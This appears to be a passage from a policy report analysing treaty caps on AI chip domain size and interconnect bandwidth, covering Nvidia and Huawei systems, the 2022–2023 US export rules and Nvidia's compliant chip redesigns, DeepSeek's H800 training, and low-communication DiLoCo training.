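The cap on chips is by far the harshest for Huawei. If such a cap binds both sides, the ratio of Nvidia's compute to Huawei's is the same as the ratio between single chips, whatever number the cap allows. With eight chips each, Nvidia would have 20 PFLOPS and Huawei about 6.

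The Ascend 910C has about a third of Blackwell's performance, so it is roughly two-thirds slower. Forrester incorrectly describes it as about 33% slower, which would leave Huawei 120 PFLOPS under the 72-chip cap.

Under the aggregate bandwidth cap, Huawei could remove chips, as in the table, or keep all 384 and slow each link to 169 GB/s. With the slower links, the machine would still have 300 PFLOPS and could exchange a given volume of expert traffic as fast as Nvidia's rack. But an all-reduce, which depends on the speed of each link, would take about five times as long as on Nvidia's rack.

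The per-chip cap leaves Nvidia's computing power intact but makes some of it harder to use. *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025) modelled training a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion weights on about 8,000 chips. Doubling scale-up bandwidth from 450 to 900 GB/s made training 1.4 times faster with 64-chip domains and 1.6 times faster with 128-chip domains. Halving it from 900 to 450 GB/s would therefore cut speed by 29–38%. The modelled chips were nearly twice as powerful as Blackwell, so today's racks would probably lose less speed.

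### The same caps in late 2026

The latest comparable machines are Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 and the 1,024-chip Atlas 950. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* reports Xu as saying that the Atlas 950, at its full size of 8,192 chips, would have 6.7 times more computing power than the Rubin rack. Huawei promised 8,000 PFLOPS on 8-bit numbers for the full-size machine, so the ratio implies about 1,200 for Nvidia's rack, or nearly 17 per chip, compared with one for an Ascend 950.

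| Cap | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Huawei Atlas 950 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 chips, 1,200 PFLOPS | 1,024 chips, 1,000 PFLOPS | 0.8× |
| 72 chips per domain | 72 chips, 1,200 PFLOPS | 72 chips, 72 PFLOPS | 0.06× |
| 129.6 TB/s aggregate bandwidth | 72 chips, 1,200 PFLOPS | 129 chips, 129 PFLOPS | 0.1× |
| 1,200 PFLOPS per domain | 72 chips, 1,200 PFLOPS | 1,024 chips, 1,000 PFLOPS | 0.8× |
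| 1 TB/s per chip, one-way | 72 chips, 1,200 PFLOPS, links 44% slower | 1,024 chips, 1,000 PFLOPS | 0.8× |

Even without a cap, Huawei's domain now has slightly less computing power than Nvidia's. Huawei claimed that the 8,192-chip version of its machine was several times faster than the Nvidia rack, but Jin (2026), in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*, applied that claim to the 1,024-chip version.

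The pattern mostly holds. A limit on chips is still the worst one for Huawei, and a limit on link speed still binds Nvidia first. But the chip limit has become much more unequal, and the aggregate bandwidth cap is now almost as harsh. Much of Huawei's recent progress went into faster links, so each unit of computing power uses more of a bandwidth allowance. Huawei could again slow the links instead of removing chips. Each of its 1,024 chips would then get 127 GB/s, which is slightly more per operation than Nvidia's rack has.

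The level of a per-chip cap also matters more than before. Huawei's Ascend 950 can send 1 TB/s, so a cap at the 900 GB/s of Nvidia's Blackwell would now prohibit full link speed on both companies' newest chips.

### What Huawei would lose in training

The tables show computing power per domain, but a training run uses many domains. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that comparing a CloudMatrix with a single Nvidia system is misleading, because owners can network either into larger clusters. In its view, performance per dollar and the number of chips each side can make are what matter.

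The earlier estimates of training speed support this objection. In the modelled runs of DeepSeek-V3, enlarging domains from 32 to 256 chips cut training time by only 2–5%. Shrinking Huawei's domains from 384 chips to 72 would therefore probably slow the training of a similar model by a few percent, even though computing power per domain would fall by 81%.

Memory limits would force a developer using Huawei's chips to change some of its training layout. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes the usual layout on Huawei's Ascend machines, in which the chips in one supernode divide a copy of the model's weights, gradients and optimiser data among themselves, and other supernodes hold further copies. Nvidia estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B takes 12,900 GB of memory, which one of its own 72-chip racks can just provide. Seventy-two of Huawei's 910C chips have about 9,200 GB, so a copy would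 have to span two domains. The developer could put half the layers in each domain, because splitting a model by layers, known as pipeline parallelism, needs little bandwidth between them.

Huawei's chief chip scientist also thinks much of the traffic can leave the fast domain. In *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, Liao (2026) writes that pipeline traffic can cross racks and the gradient exchange can span data halls.

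The objection is weaker for larger models. Tithi and colleagues found that the benefit of larger domains levelled off once all expert traffic fitted inside one. With 100 GB/s of scale-out bandwidth per chip, this happened at 64 chips for the 1.8-trillion-weight model and at 512 for one with 29 trillion. A 72-chip cap would therefore hamper Chinese laboratories more once they train the models of 10 to 40 trillion weights that Liao expects. It would also prevent American developers from moving to the larger domains on Nvidia's roadmap.

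Huawei's own figures imply a much greater loss. According to Zhidongxi's *通信墙不破，AI Agent算力不立！华为超节点“黑科技”详解* (2026), the company says its interconnect raises the productive use of a 100,000-chip cluster's computing power from 20% to 35%. That is a 1.75-fold gain, well below the 2.75-fold gain in the simulation Wang cited. Lin (2026), in *华为昇腾960超节点落地 AI算力竞争从单芯片转向系统工程*, points out that no third party has verified the larger figure. That figure is also relative to eight-chip servers, so it overstates what Huawei would lose by going down to 72 chips.

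### What it would lose in inference

CloudMatrix's advantage is better established in inference, and Forrester describes the machine as purpose-built for inference. Huawei's DeepSeek-R1 test put one expert on each of 320 dies. Seventy-two chips have only 144 dies, so most of those dies would have to hold two or three experts.

Generating text also depends on how fast chips can read weights from memory. Seventy-two of Huawei's chips can read about 230 TB/s in total, compared with 576 TB/s for Nvidia's rack. An operator could serve as many users by running more domains side by side, but each user might wait longer for an answer. Short waits are a high priority in software for these machines. *UBEP* (2026), for example, replaces synchronisation across the whole group with lightweight signals between pairs of chips to speed up expert traffic.

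A domain cap might therefore slow Huawei's inference more noticeably than its training, the reverse of what most proposed caps aim for.

### Compensating with a faster cluster network

Huawei could recover some of the lost speed through the scale-out network. CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack both have 50 GB/s of scale-out bandwidth per chip, but Huawei's chip is slower, so it has about three times as much bandwidth per operation.

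In Tithi and colleagues' model, raising scale-out bandwidth from 100 to 200 GB/s per chip improved performance by about 30% when domains were too small for the expert traffic. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes a real cluster that relies on high scale-out bandwidth, with an 800 Gb/s InfiniBand connection for every chip in its eight-chip servers.

According to a Chinese summary of his session with journalists, Xu said that bandwidth per chip falls from 1.8 TB/s inside Nvidia's rack to 0.2 TB/s outside it, whereas Huawei's newer links can provide up to 0.8 TB/s between racks. These figures probably count both directions. If a treaty capped domains at 72 chips but allowed 0.8 TB/s per chip between them, Huawei would lose very little.

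Suppose the owner of 100,000 Ascend 910C chips raised scale-out bandwidth from 50 to 200 GB/s per chip, about half what CloudMatrix provides inside its domain. By a rough calculation, a network with two layers of switches and optical links throughout would need six more 800 Gb/s modules per chip.

The power saving Huawei claims for its near-packaged optics implies that an ordinary 800 Gb/s module uses at least 11 watts. The additional modules would then draw about 7 megawatts, or 5% of the cluster's power, not counting the extra switches.

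At an illustrative failure rate of 1% a year, 600,000 additional modules would produce about 16 failures a day. For comparison, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (Tao, 2026) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 run on 16,000 chips had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. A failed module does not have to stop a run if traffic can take another path.

These costs are substantial but probably acceptable to an owner who already builds optical supernodes, which use even more modules per chip. Smaller domains would also need fewer internal optical links. To stop owners from compensating this way, negotiators would have to cap the scale-out network as well.

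### If Huawei's chips catch up

If both sides had equally powerful chips, a limit on chips per domain would leave them with the same computing power per domain. Huawei would still have more existing machines to break up because its domains are larger, but that would be a one-time disadvantage.

Huawei's published plans do not suggest that its chips will catch up soon. According to Yang, Wang said the company would release the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, and that computing power would keep doubling. The Ascend 960, due in 2027, reaches about 2 PFLOPS on 8-bit numbers. Two more doublings would bring the 980 to about 8 PFLOPS, half the figure implied for Nvidia's 2026 chip.

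A 72-chip cap would cut Nvidia's planned 1,152-GPU domain by 94% and the 1,024-chip Atlas 950 by 93%, but Nvidia would still keep far more computing power because its chips are stronger.

### How each side describes substitution

Huawei openly presents large systems as an answer to weak chips, and describes its goal as meeting long-term demand with the manufacturing processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland". ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) calls this Xu's "group army" approach. Tao says more bluntly that if a single chip cannot win, system engineering has to make up the difference.

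Xu also presents large domains as more than a workaround. He told journalists that Huawei led the world in joining many chips into one computer. He said the research began before US sanctions and that he expected the whole industry to take the same route. But sanctions did shape the result. In TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*, he describes having to redesign everything from optical components to interconnect chips after losing access to foreign technology.

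The approach has spread beyond Huawei. Chen (2026) reports in *一文看懂昇腾超节点* that in July 2026 an industry consortium and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, published a supernode definition that 38 organisations had helped to write. Tao reports that ZTE, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX also exhibited supernodes that month. A low domain cap would therefore affect much of the Chinese industry.

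American assessments differ. Patel and colleagues judged Huawei to be a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in scale-up systems. Anthropic, in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) to the US Commerce Department, accepted that Huawei could nominally match Nvidia's systems, but stressed that Huawei's chip did half as much computing per watt. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, write that analysts generally see Nvidia's older H200 as ahead of Ascend chips in cluster-scale networking, though the gap narrows when Chinese developers tune their systems closely. The H200 comes in eight-chip domains, so this judgement probably reflects the maturity of the wider network and software, and does not contradict Patel and colleagues' view of scale-up.

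US officials have spoken mainly about chips. IFP quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying the administration had kept limits on China's access to the "most high-end chips". It also cites a White House AI adviser as saying the government would approve exports only in quantities that preserved America's lead in computing power.

### Implications for bargaining

Neither government appears to have taken a public position on domain size, so the points below are inferences from their wider policies and the calculations above.

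Washington would probably welcome a cap on chips per domain because it would leave Nvidia's current racks alone and remove an advantage that Chinese companies built despite US export controls. Beijing would probably refuse for the same reason. Tang and Tran describe a sustained Chinese effort to reduce dependence on American chips, and cite reports that regulators made some import approvals conditional on purchases of domestic chips. Xu, who does not speak for the government, said China still needed to speed up its AI development, but he thought it might come to share American developers' concerns once it felt the same risks.

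Beijing could respond by proposing a cap on link speed per chip, which would restrict Nvidia first. A cap on computing power per domain looks more even-handed, but whom it restricted would depend on its level. A cap of 1,200 PFLOPS would permit today's Rubin rack and the 1,024-chip Atlas 950 but block Nvidia's planned 144-chip rack and Huawei's full-size Ascend 960E.

The disagreement over how much large domains help could obstruct a deal. If Beijing believes Huawei's 2.75-fold figure, it will demand a large concession for giving up large domains. Washington would have little reason to grant one if it believes the independent estimates of a few percent. But if Chinese engineers privately agree with those estimates, Beijing could trade large domains away with little harm to its training.

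China might accept a domain cap more readily if it came with a limit that restricts the United States more. IFP projected that, with exports banned and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. An equal ceiling on each side's total training compute would therefore constrain American developers first. Washington could accept that ceiling in exchange for a limit on domain size, but it would give up the larger advantage.

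## What happened when the United States capped chip bandwidth

For a year from October 2022, US export rules let Nvidia sell powerful AI chips to China as long as the links between chips were slow enough. This is the closest thing to a real trial of an interconnect cap. It differed from a treaty in that China had not agreed to it, no inspector checked how buyers connected the chips, and Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers. But Nvidia and the Chinese developer DeepSeek both had to adapt to the limit, and they left a detailed record of how.

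### An older control on joining computers

The United States restricted interconnect equipment long before it restricted AI chips. Export category 4A003.g covers equipment designed to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 GB/s one-way. This rule suited supercomputers with special-purpose networks. But it exempts ordinary network adapters, and builders of modern clusters need little other interconnect equipment. A standard 400 Gb/s adapter carries 50 GB/s, 25 times the threshold.

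The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls, describes a typical supercomputer in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as thousands of computing cores in one place, joined by a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. In the same document, it told a commenter that it would not classify a router or switch as computer equipment. Its new controls on AI hardware therefore applied to chips and the computers containing them, but not to the switches that join those computers into a cluster.

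### The 2022 threshold and the chips built to fit it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to sell certain AI chips to China, and the bureau would normally refuse one. The requirement applied only to chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800. The second was a total input and output bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s, excluding links to memory.

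The drafters had settled several questions about how to measure chips. Bandwidth included both directions, compute excluded speedups from sparsity, and a chip's score was based on whichever number format made it highest. The figures came from the manufacturer's manual or brochure. A commenter still asked the bureau to explain how to add up the bandwidth.

Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both tests, with a score of 4,992 and exactly 600 GB/s over NVLink. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* describes as essentially an A100 with slower links. The rule also covered any chip that its owner could program to reach 600 GB/s, so slowing the links with a simple software setting would not have been enough. Nvidia said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

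In March 2023, Nvidia announced the H800, a version of the H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. According to Reuters' *US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China*, the H800 had as much computing power as the H100 at some settings used in AI work.

The table applies the 2022 and 2023 chip thresholds to five Nvidia chips, two of which (the H800 and the H20) came out after 2022.

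| Chip | Dense 16-bit compute | Processing score | NVLink, two-way | 2022 thresholds | 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 TFLOPS | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 312 TFLOPS | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 989 TFLOPS | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 989 TFLOPS | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 148 TFLOPS | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Allowed | Allowed |

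The rule restricted a chip only if it reached both the processing and bandwidth thresholds, so a chip with slow enough links could have any amount of computing power and remain unrestricted. The H800 scored more than three times the processing threshold and was still legal to sell.

The rule also slowed only one of the two networks that a training run uses, cutting the speed of the scale-up links by 56%. For the scale-out network, which carries the gradients, a buyer could still give each H800 a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand port, the same as in a typical H100 cluster.

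### Why the government dropped the bandwidth test

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that a new rule "removes 'interconnect bandwidth' as a parameter for identifying restricted chips". It cited public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. In the rule itself, the bureau explained that it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A senior official confirmed that the A800 and H800 were the targets, according to Stars and Stripes (2023).

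(One passage in the new rule contradicts this. In replying to the commenter who had asked about adding up bandwidth, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the parameter. The revised thresholds contain no bandwidth test, so the reply is probably a drafting error.)

The new rule kept the threshold of 4,800, renamed the score "total processing performance" and gave a clearer formula for it. It also introduced performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.

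The bureau wanted the density test to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called such substitutions "chiplet workarounds". Below the main thresholds, a second tier covered data centre chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify the government before selling these chips to China, and the government had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

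Removing the bandwidth test also extended the controls to chips that had never had fast links. Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA's China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs* quotes a securities filing in which Nvidia listed the affected products. They included the L40, the L40S and the RTX 4090 gaming card, none of which supports NVLink. The old test had probably helped to separate chips for large clusters from chips for other purposes. The bureau now did this partly by exempting chips that scored below 4,800 and were neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

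The bureau still wanted to limit networks, and in the same document it asked industry for ways to stop large groups of chips from working together. It offered to exempt suitable products from the controls. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely with one another but could not send data outside the set, or could not receive data from outside it, at more than 1 GB/s. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using keys held in tamper-proof hardware.

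Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export administration, explained the reason at a briefing in November, which the trade newsletter WTTL published in edited form. She said the existing controls limited individual chips, but that developers could reach the same capabilities by networking many of them. She asked for technical solutions that could place "hard limits on the number of chips in a network".

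This proposal was far stricter than the threshold the bureau was abandoning. A limit of 1 GB/s shared among 256 chips gives each chip about 4 MB/s, roughly 1/13,000 of the bandwidth of a 400 Gb/s port. If each set of chips held one copy of Llama 3.1 405B, a ring all-reduce would take at least 27 minutes per training step, compared with 6.2 seconds for Meta's entire step. Restricting one direction would be enough, because each copy must send and receive gradients. The limit is still 8,000 times looser than the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart later proposed.

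### The H20: weak compute and full-speed links

Nvidia again designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit the rule, this time by cutting computing power instead of bandwidth. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing power but the full 900 GB/s of NVLink. Its processing score of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which the notification tier begins. If its area is the same as the H100's 814 square millimetres, its density is about 2.9, also just below the 3.2 that would have required notification at its score.

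The H20 has about 15 times as much link bandwidth per unit of computing power as the H800 (3 GB/s per TFLOPS one-way, compared with 0.2). It seldom has to wait for data from other chips, but a developer would need about 13,700 H20s to match the peak computing power of 2,048 H800s.

Chinese companies could buy that many. In April 2025, IFP estimated that there were about a million H20s in China and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million. It described the chip as 20% faster than the H100 at inference, and argued that Tencent had probably used H20s to train a large model called Hunyuan-Large. Tencent's published code mentions H20s, which suggests this, but the evidence is incomplete because the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining.

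Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the U.S. government had told it that H20 exports violated a separate restriction on supercomputers in China. The government later approved limited sales, according to IFP.

### How DeepSeek trained on the slower chips

The best-documented model trained on H800s is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that training used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran continuously.

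*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later account of the hardware, compares the two networks. Inside a server, NVLink offered 200 GB/s one way, of which the engineers could use about 160. Between servers, each InfiniBand port offered 50 GB/s, of which they counted on about 40. The links inside a server were therefore about four times as fast as those between servers, compared with nine times in an ordinary H100 server.

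DeepSeek divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. It avoided tensor parallelism, which would have put the most traffic on the slowed NVLink connections. Developers often use tensor parallelism to fit a model into memory, but DeepSeek's engineers, who called it "costly", reduced memory use enough to do without it.

DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers, so much of the expert traffic had to cross InfiniBand. Without a limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight different servers. To reduce the traffic, DeepSeek made the router choose each token's experts from at most four servers. The software also sent each token to a server only once over InfiniBand, then forwarded it over NVLink to the chips that held its experts.

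If the router chose experts at random, a token's eight experts would be in 5.3 servers on average. Limiting them to four servers cuts InfiniBand traffic by about a quarter, in addition to the saving from sending only one copy to each server. The limit also means the router sometimes can't use an expert it would otherwise have chosen.

Even after these changes, communication between servers would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek overlapped the two with a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches of text into the pipeline from both ends and runs the computation for one batch during the communication for another. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's parameters, which uses more memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* notes that later work found the two-way feeding unnecessary.

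Hiding the communication also used computing power. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or 15%, for moving data instead of doing the model's calculations. Its engineers said this limited throughput and asked chip makers for dedicated communication hardware.

The export rule does not explain all of these compromises. When a token's eight experts are spread across four servers, it needs about two experts in each. NVLink can forward about four tokens in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one. NVLink therefore had spare capacity even after Nvidia slowed it, and the bottleneck was InfiniBand, which the rule did not affect. Nvidia's engineers made similar changes when they trained the same model on unrestricted H100s, and they also reserved 20 processing units per chip. The rule's clearest effect was to make tensor parallelism less attractive.

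The speed of the run also suggests a small loss. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, so DeepSeek-V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over 2.788 million GPU hours, that is about 330 × 10^12 operations per second per chip. Nvidia's tuned runs of the same model on H100s reached 368 × 10^12, about 11% more. The comparison is approximate because the two teams may have counted operations differently and Nvidia used later software.

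### From a halved link to a hundredfold cut

Slower NVLink would have affected a dense model more directly, because a dense model would have needed tensor parallelism. When Llama 3.1 405B is trained in the layout described earlier, each chip sends about 240 GB of tensor traffic per step, which takes about half a second on an H100 and 1.2 seconds on an H800. If the software hid none of the extra time, each step would take about 11% longer. A developer could make up for that with 11% more chips or another week of training for every two months.

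A mild cut in per-chip bandwidth probably has little effect on a competent developer. A much deeper cut would have a disproportionately larger effect, because chips could no longer finish communicating while they compute. The 2022 rule reduced link speed by a factor of at most 2.25, and only inside servers.

Suppose a cap instead reduced InfiniBand bandwidth a hundredfold, from 50 to 0.5 GB/s per chip. Llama's gradient exchange would take about 25 seconds per step, four times as long as the whole step takes now. DeepSeek's expert traffic would take about a hundred times as long as its computation, and its two-month run would last about 15 years. DeepSeek would choose another layout, perhaps keeping each group of experts inside one server, but it would still have to exchange gradients between servers, and its techniques for hiding communication would not be enough.

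DeepSeek's success also had causes unrelated to its network. The model used only 37 billion of its weights for each token, so training took about a twentieth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. A run on 2,048 chips also puts less strain on a network than one on tens of thousands.

DeepSeek also had access to other hardware for its research. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had assembled about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 rule took effect. The published GPU hours cover the final training run but not the earlier experiments, so DeepSeek may have used the A100s to develop the model's design. It may also have used smuggled chips. IFP nevertheless believes that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 mostly on H800s and H20s, which it could buy legally. H800s were on sale for nearly seven months, long enough for DeepSeek to buy far more than 2,048.

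These alternatives weaken the claim that slow links forced DeepSeek to become more efficient. Unless DeepSeek misreported what it used for the final run, they do less to weaken the claim that a developer can train a strong model on chips with slower links. DeepSeek's chief executive seemed more concerned about access to chips than about their links. IFP quotes him as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

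Nvidia's response may be the more general lesson for treaty drafters. Nvidia offered a chip that complied with the bandwidth threshold within weeks, while the government took a year to change the rule. When the government then restricted computing power, Nvidia reduced computing power and restored the bandwidth. A treaty threshold for individual chips would give manufacturers the same incentive to comply with the exact wording while preserving as much training performance as possible. A cap on the total traffic leaving a group of chips would be harder to get around by redesigning the chip, because it would apply to whatever hardware the owner installed.

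### The rules in 2026

In January 2026, the United States began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. According to Tang and Tran, exporters must certify that total shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users, and must disclose who will use the chips remotely. The chips must also pass through a US testing laboratory, which makes them subject to a 25% tariff. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and the full 900 GB/s of NVLink, so the United States now licenses a chip that exceeds both 2022 thresholds. The main thresholds for AI chips have not used interconnect bandwidth since 2023. A bandwidth test remains in a lower category, which IFP described as still in force in April 2025. That category covers chips with either 150 GB/s of two-way bandwidth or 8 trillion operations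 per second, and restricts their sale to countries such as Iran and North Korea and their use in Chinese supercomputers. Every modern AI chip far exceeds the processing figure, so the bandwidth test makes no practical difference to them.

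## Experiments with training that communicates rarely

The case for capping a cluster's network weakens if groups of chips can exchange updates hundreds of times less often than in ordinary training, as they do in DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Google researchers have since compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of up to 10 billion weights. Quality dropped little with a few large groups of chips, but it dropped more as the number of groups rose.

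### How DiLoCo works

Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and has its own share of the training text. Training repeats four steps:

1. All groups start from the same weights.
2. Each group trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimiser, usually AdamW, and averages gradients only among its own chips.
3. Each group works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round, and the groups average these net changes.
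4. A second, "outer" optimiser applies the average change to the starting weights, and every group continues from the result.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 1.00 and ends it at 1.10 in one group and 1.06 in another. An older method, local SGD or federated averaging, adds the average change of +0.08 directly, giving 1.08. DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been rising would probably end up above 1.08. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *DiLoCo* that plain averaging performed poorly compared with Nesterov momentum.

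The net changes contain one number per weight, as a gradient does. Each exchange therefore moves as much data as an exchange in ordinary training, but happens only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. With H = 500, a 128-chip Llama pod would send its 1,620 GB once every 52 minutes instead of every 6.2 seconds. This would lower the average rate from 260 GB/s to about 0.5 GB/s.

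The link speed a run needs may fall by much less than a factor of H, because basic DiLoCo sends everything in one burst while the chips wait. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed between sites for a model of Llama's size. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 324 Gb/s and DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 34 Gb/s, about a tenth. To keep them computing 50% of the time, ordinary training needed 127 Gb/s and DiLoCo needed 2 Gb/s.

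### The first experiments

Researchers introduced federated averaging in 2017 to train models on mobile phones without collecting the owners' data. It did not look promising for large models. In 2021 Ortiz and colleagues tested local SGD on image classifiers and found that quality declined with 16 or more groups.

In their main 2023 test, Douillard and colleagues trained a language model with 150 million weights, using eight groups and H = 500. They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 15 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. DiLoCo reached 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary training with the same amount of computation and number of steps.

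That baseline used a batch eight times the normal size, which made it easier to beat. Ordinary training with the normal batch size and eight times as many steps used the same amount of computing and reached 14.72, but it took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore saved time and traffic but used its computing less efficiently than the best alternative.

Raising H, the interval between exchanges, from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%. But adding groups brought little benefit. Each new group contributed its own computing and text, so a run with 64 groups used eight times the computing of a run with eight, yet perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96.

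### Spreading the exchange over time

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) dealt with the burst in three ways. They divided the model into fragments of three layers and exchanged each fragment at a different time, which cut peak traffic eightfold for a 24-layer model. The groups also kept training while a fragment was in transit, and each group sent its changes as 4-bit numbers.

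They tested all three on a model with a billion weights, using two groups and H = 100. After 250 billion tokens, streaming and ordinary training had the same loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces). Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 TB and streaming 11 TB, or 400 times less. Rare exchanges account for a factor of 100 and the 4-bit numbers for the remaining factor of four. In their simulation, over a 1 Gb/s link, the run would take 1,097 hours with ordinary training and under nine hours with streaming. With unlimited bandwidth, both would take just under seven hours.

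Streaming DiLoCo also tolerates delay. In tests on a smaller model, applying a fragment's update up to ten steps late raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Ten training steps of a large model can take a minute or more, so a treaty limit on latency between groups would have little effect on this kind of training.

### How the loss changes with model size

Charles and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with one, two, four or eight groups, and tuned the settings separately for each combination. H was 30 throughout, and every run of a given size used the same amount of text. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion weights, using settings predicted from the smaller runs. The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of ordinary training.

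| Model size (weights) | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not run |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not run |

Loss falls slowly as developers add computing, so these small percentages correspond to larger percentage differences in computing. On the curve Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, lowering loss by 1.1% takes about 26% more computing, to train a model with about 12% more weights on correspondingly more text. The penalty for four groups at 10 billion weights is equivalent to about 6% more computing.

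The penalty shrinks steadily up to 2.4 billion weights. If the fitted curves continued, training with four groups would match ordinary training at about 4 billion weights and have about 0.3% lower loss at 10 billion. In the 10-billion-weight run, its loss was instead 0.3% higher. Imperfect settings may explain the difference, because Charles and colleagues did not tune them directly on the two largest models. But the prediction that DiLoCo overtakes ordinary training at larger sizes has so far held only for two groups.

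The choice of baseline also makes DiLoCo look slightly better. Adding the outer optimiser to a single group, which saves no traffic, lowered the loss by 0.2–0.4% for models above 300 million weights. Compared with that stronger baseline, dividing the chips into four groups raised the loss by 0.6% at 2.4 billion weights and 0.5% at 10 billion, so the penalty still shrinks with model size, but slowly.

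DiLoCo adds settings that developers must choose, and tuning them on a frontier model would take too much compute. Charles and colleagues found that the best step size for the outer optimiser depends on H and the number of groups but hardly on model size, so a developer can find it with small models. *DistP* (2026) gives rules for transferring settings from a small run to a larger one without fitting new scaling laws.

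### Groups that do not wait for one another

In the versions above, one slow or broken group holds up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes that dependence. Each group sends its fragments to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for the rest. A group that falls behind picks up the latest weights and continues training.

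The largest model in the direct comparison had 9 billion weights and was trained with eight groups and H = 24. It averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 56.2. A model with 5 billion weights, trained much longer on a trillion tokens, also performed about as well as it did with ordinary training. So did two mixture-of-experts models, although their result was less certain in advance because the software could balance the load on the experts only within each group, not across the whole run.

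Some results are less favourable. At 2 billion weights, moving from eight groups to 16 left the text average unchanged but lowered the image average from 37.6 to 33.6. The team also cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues, in which another DiLoCo variant did worse than ordinary training, and later fine-tuning did not close the gap.

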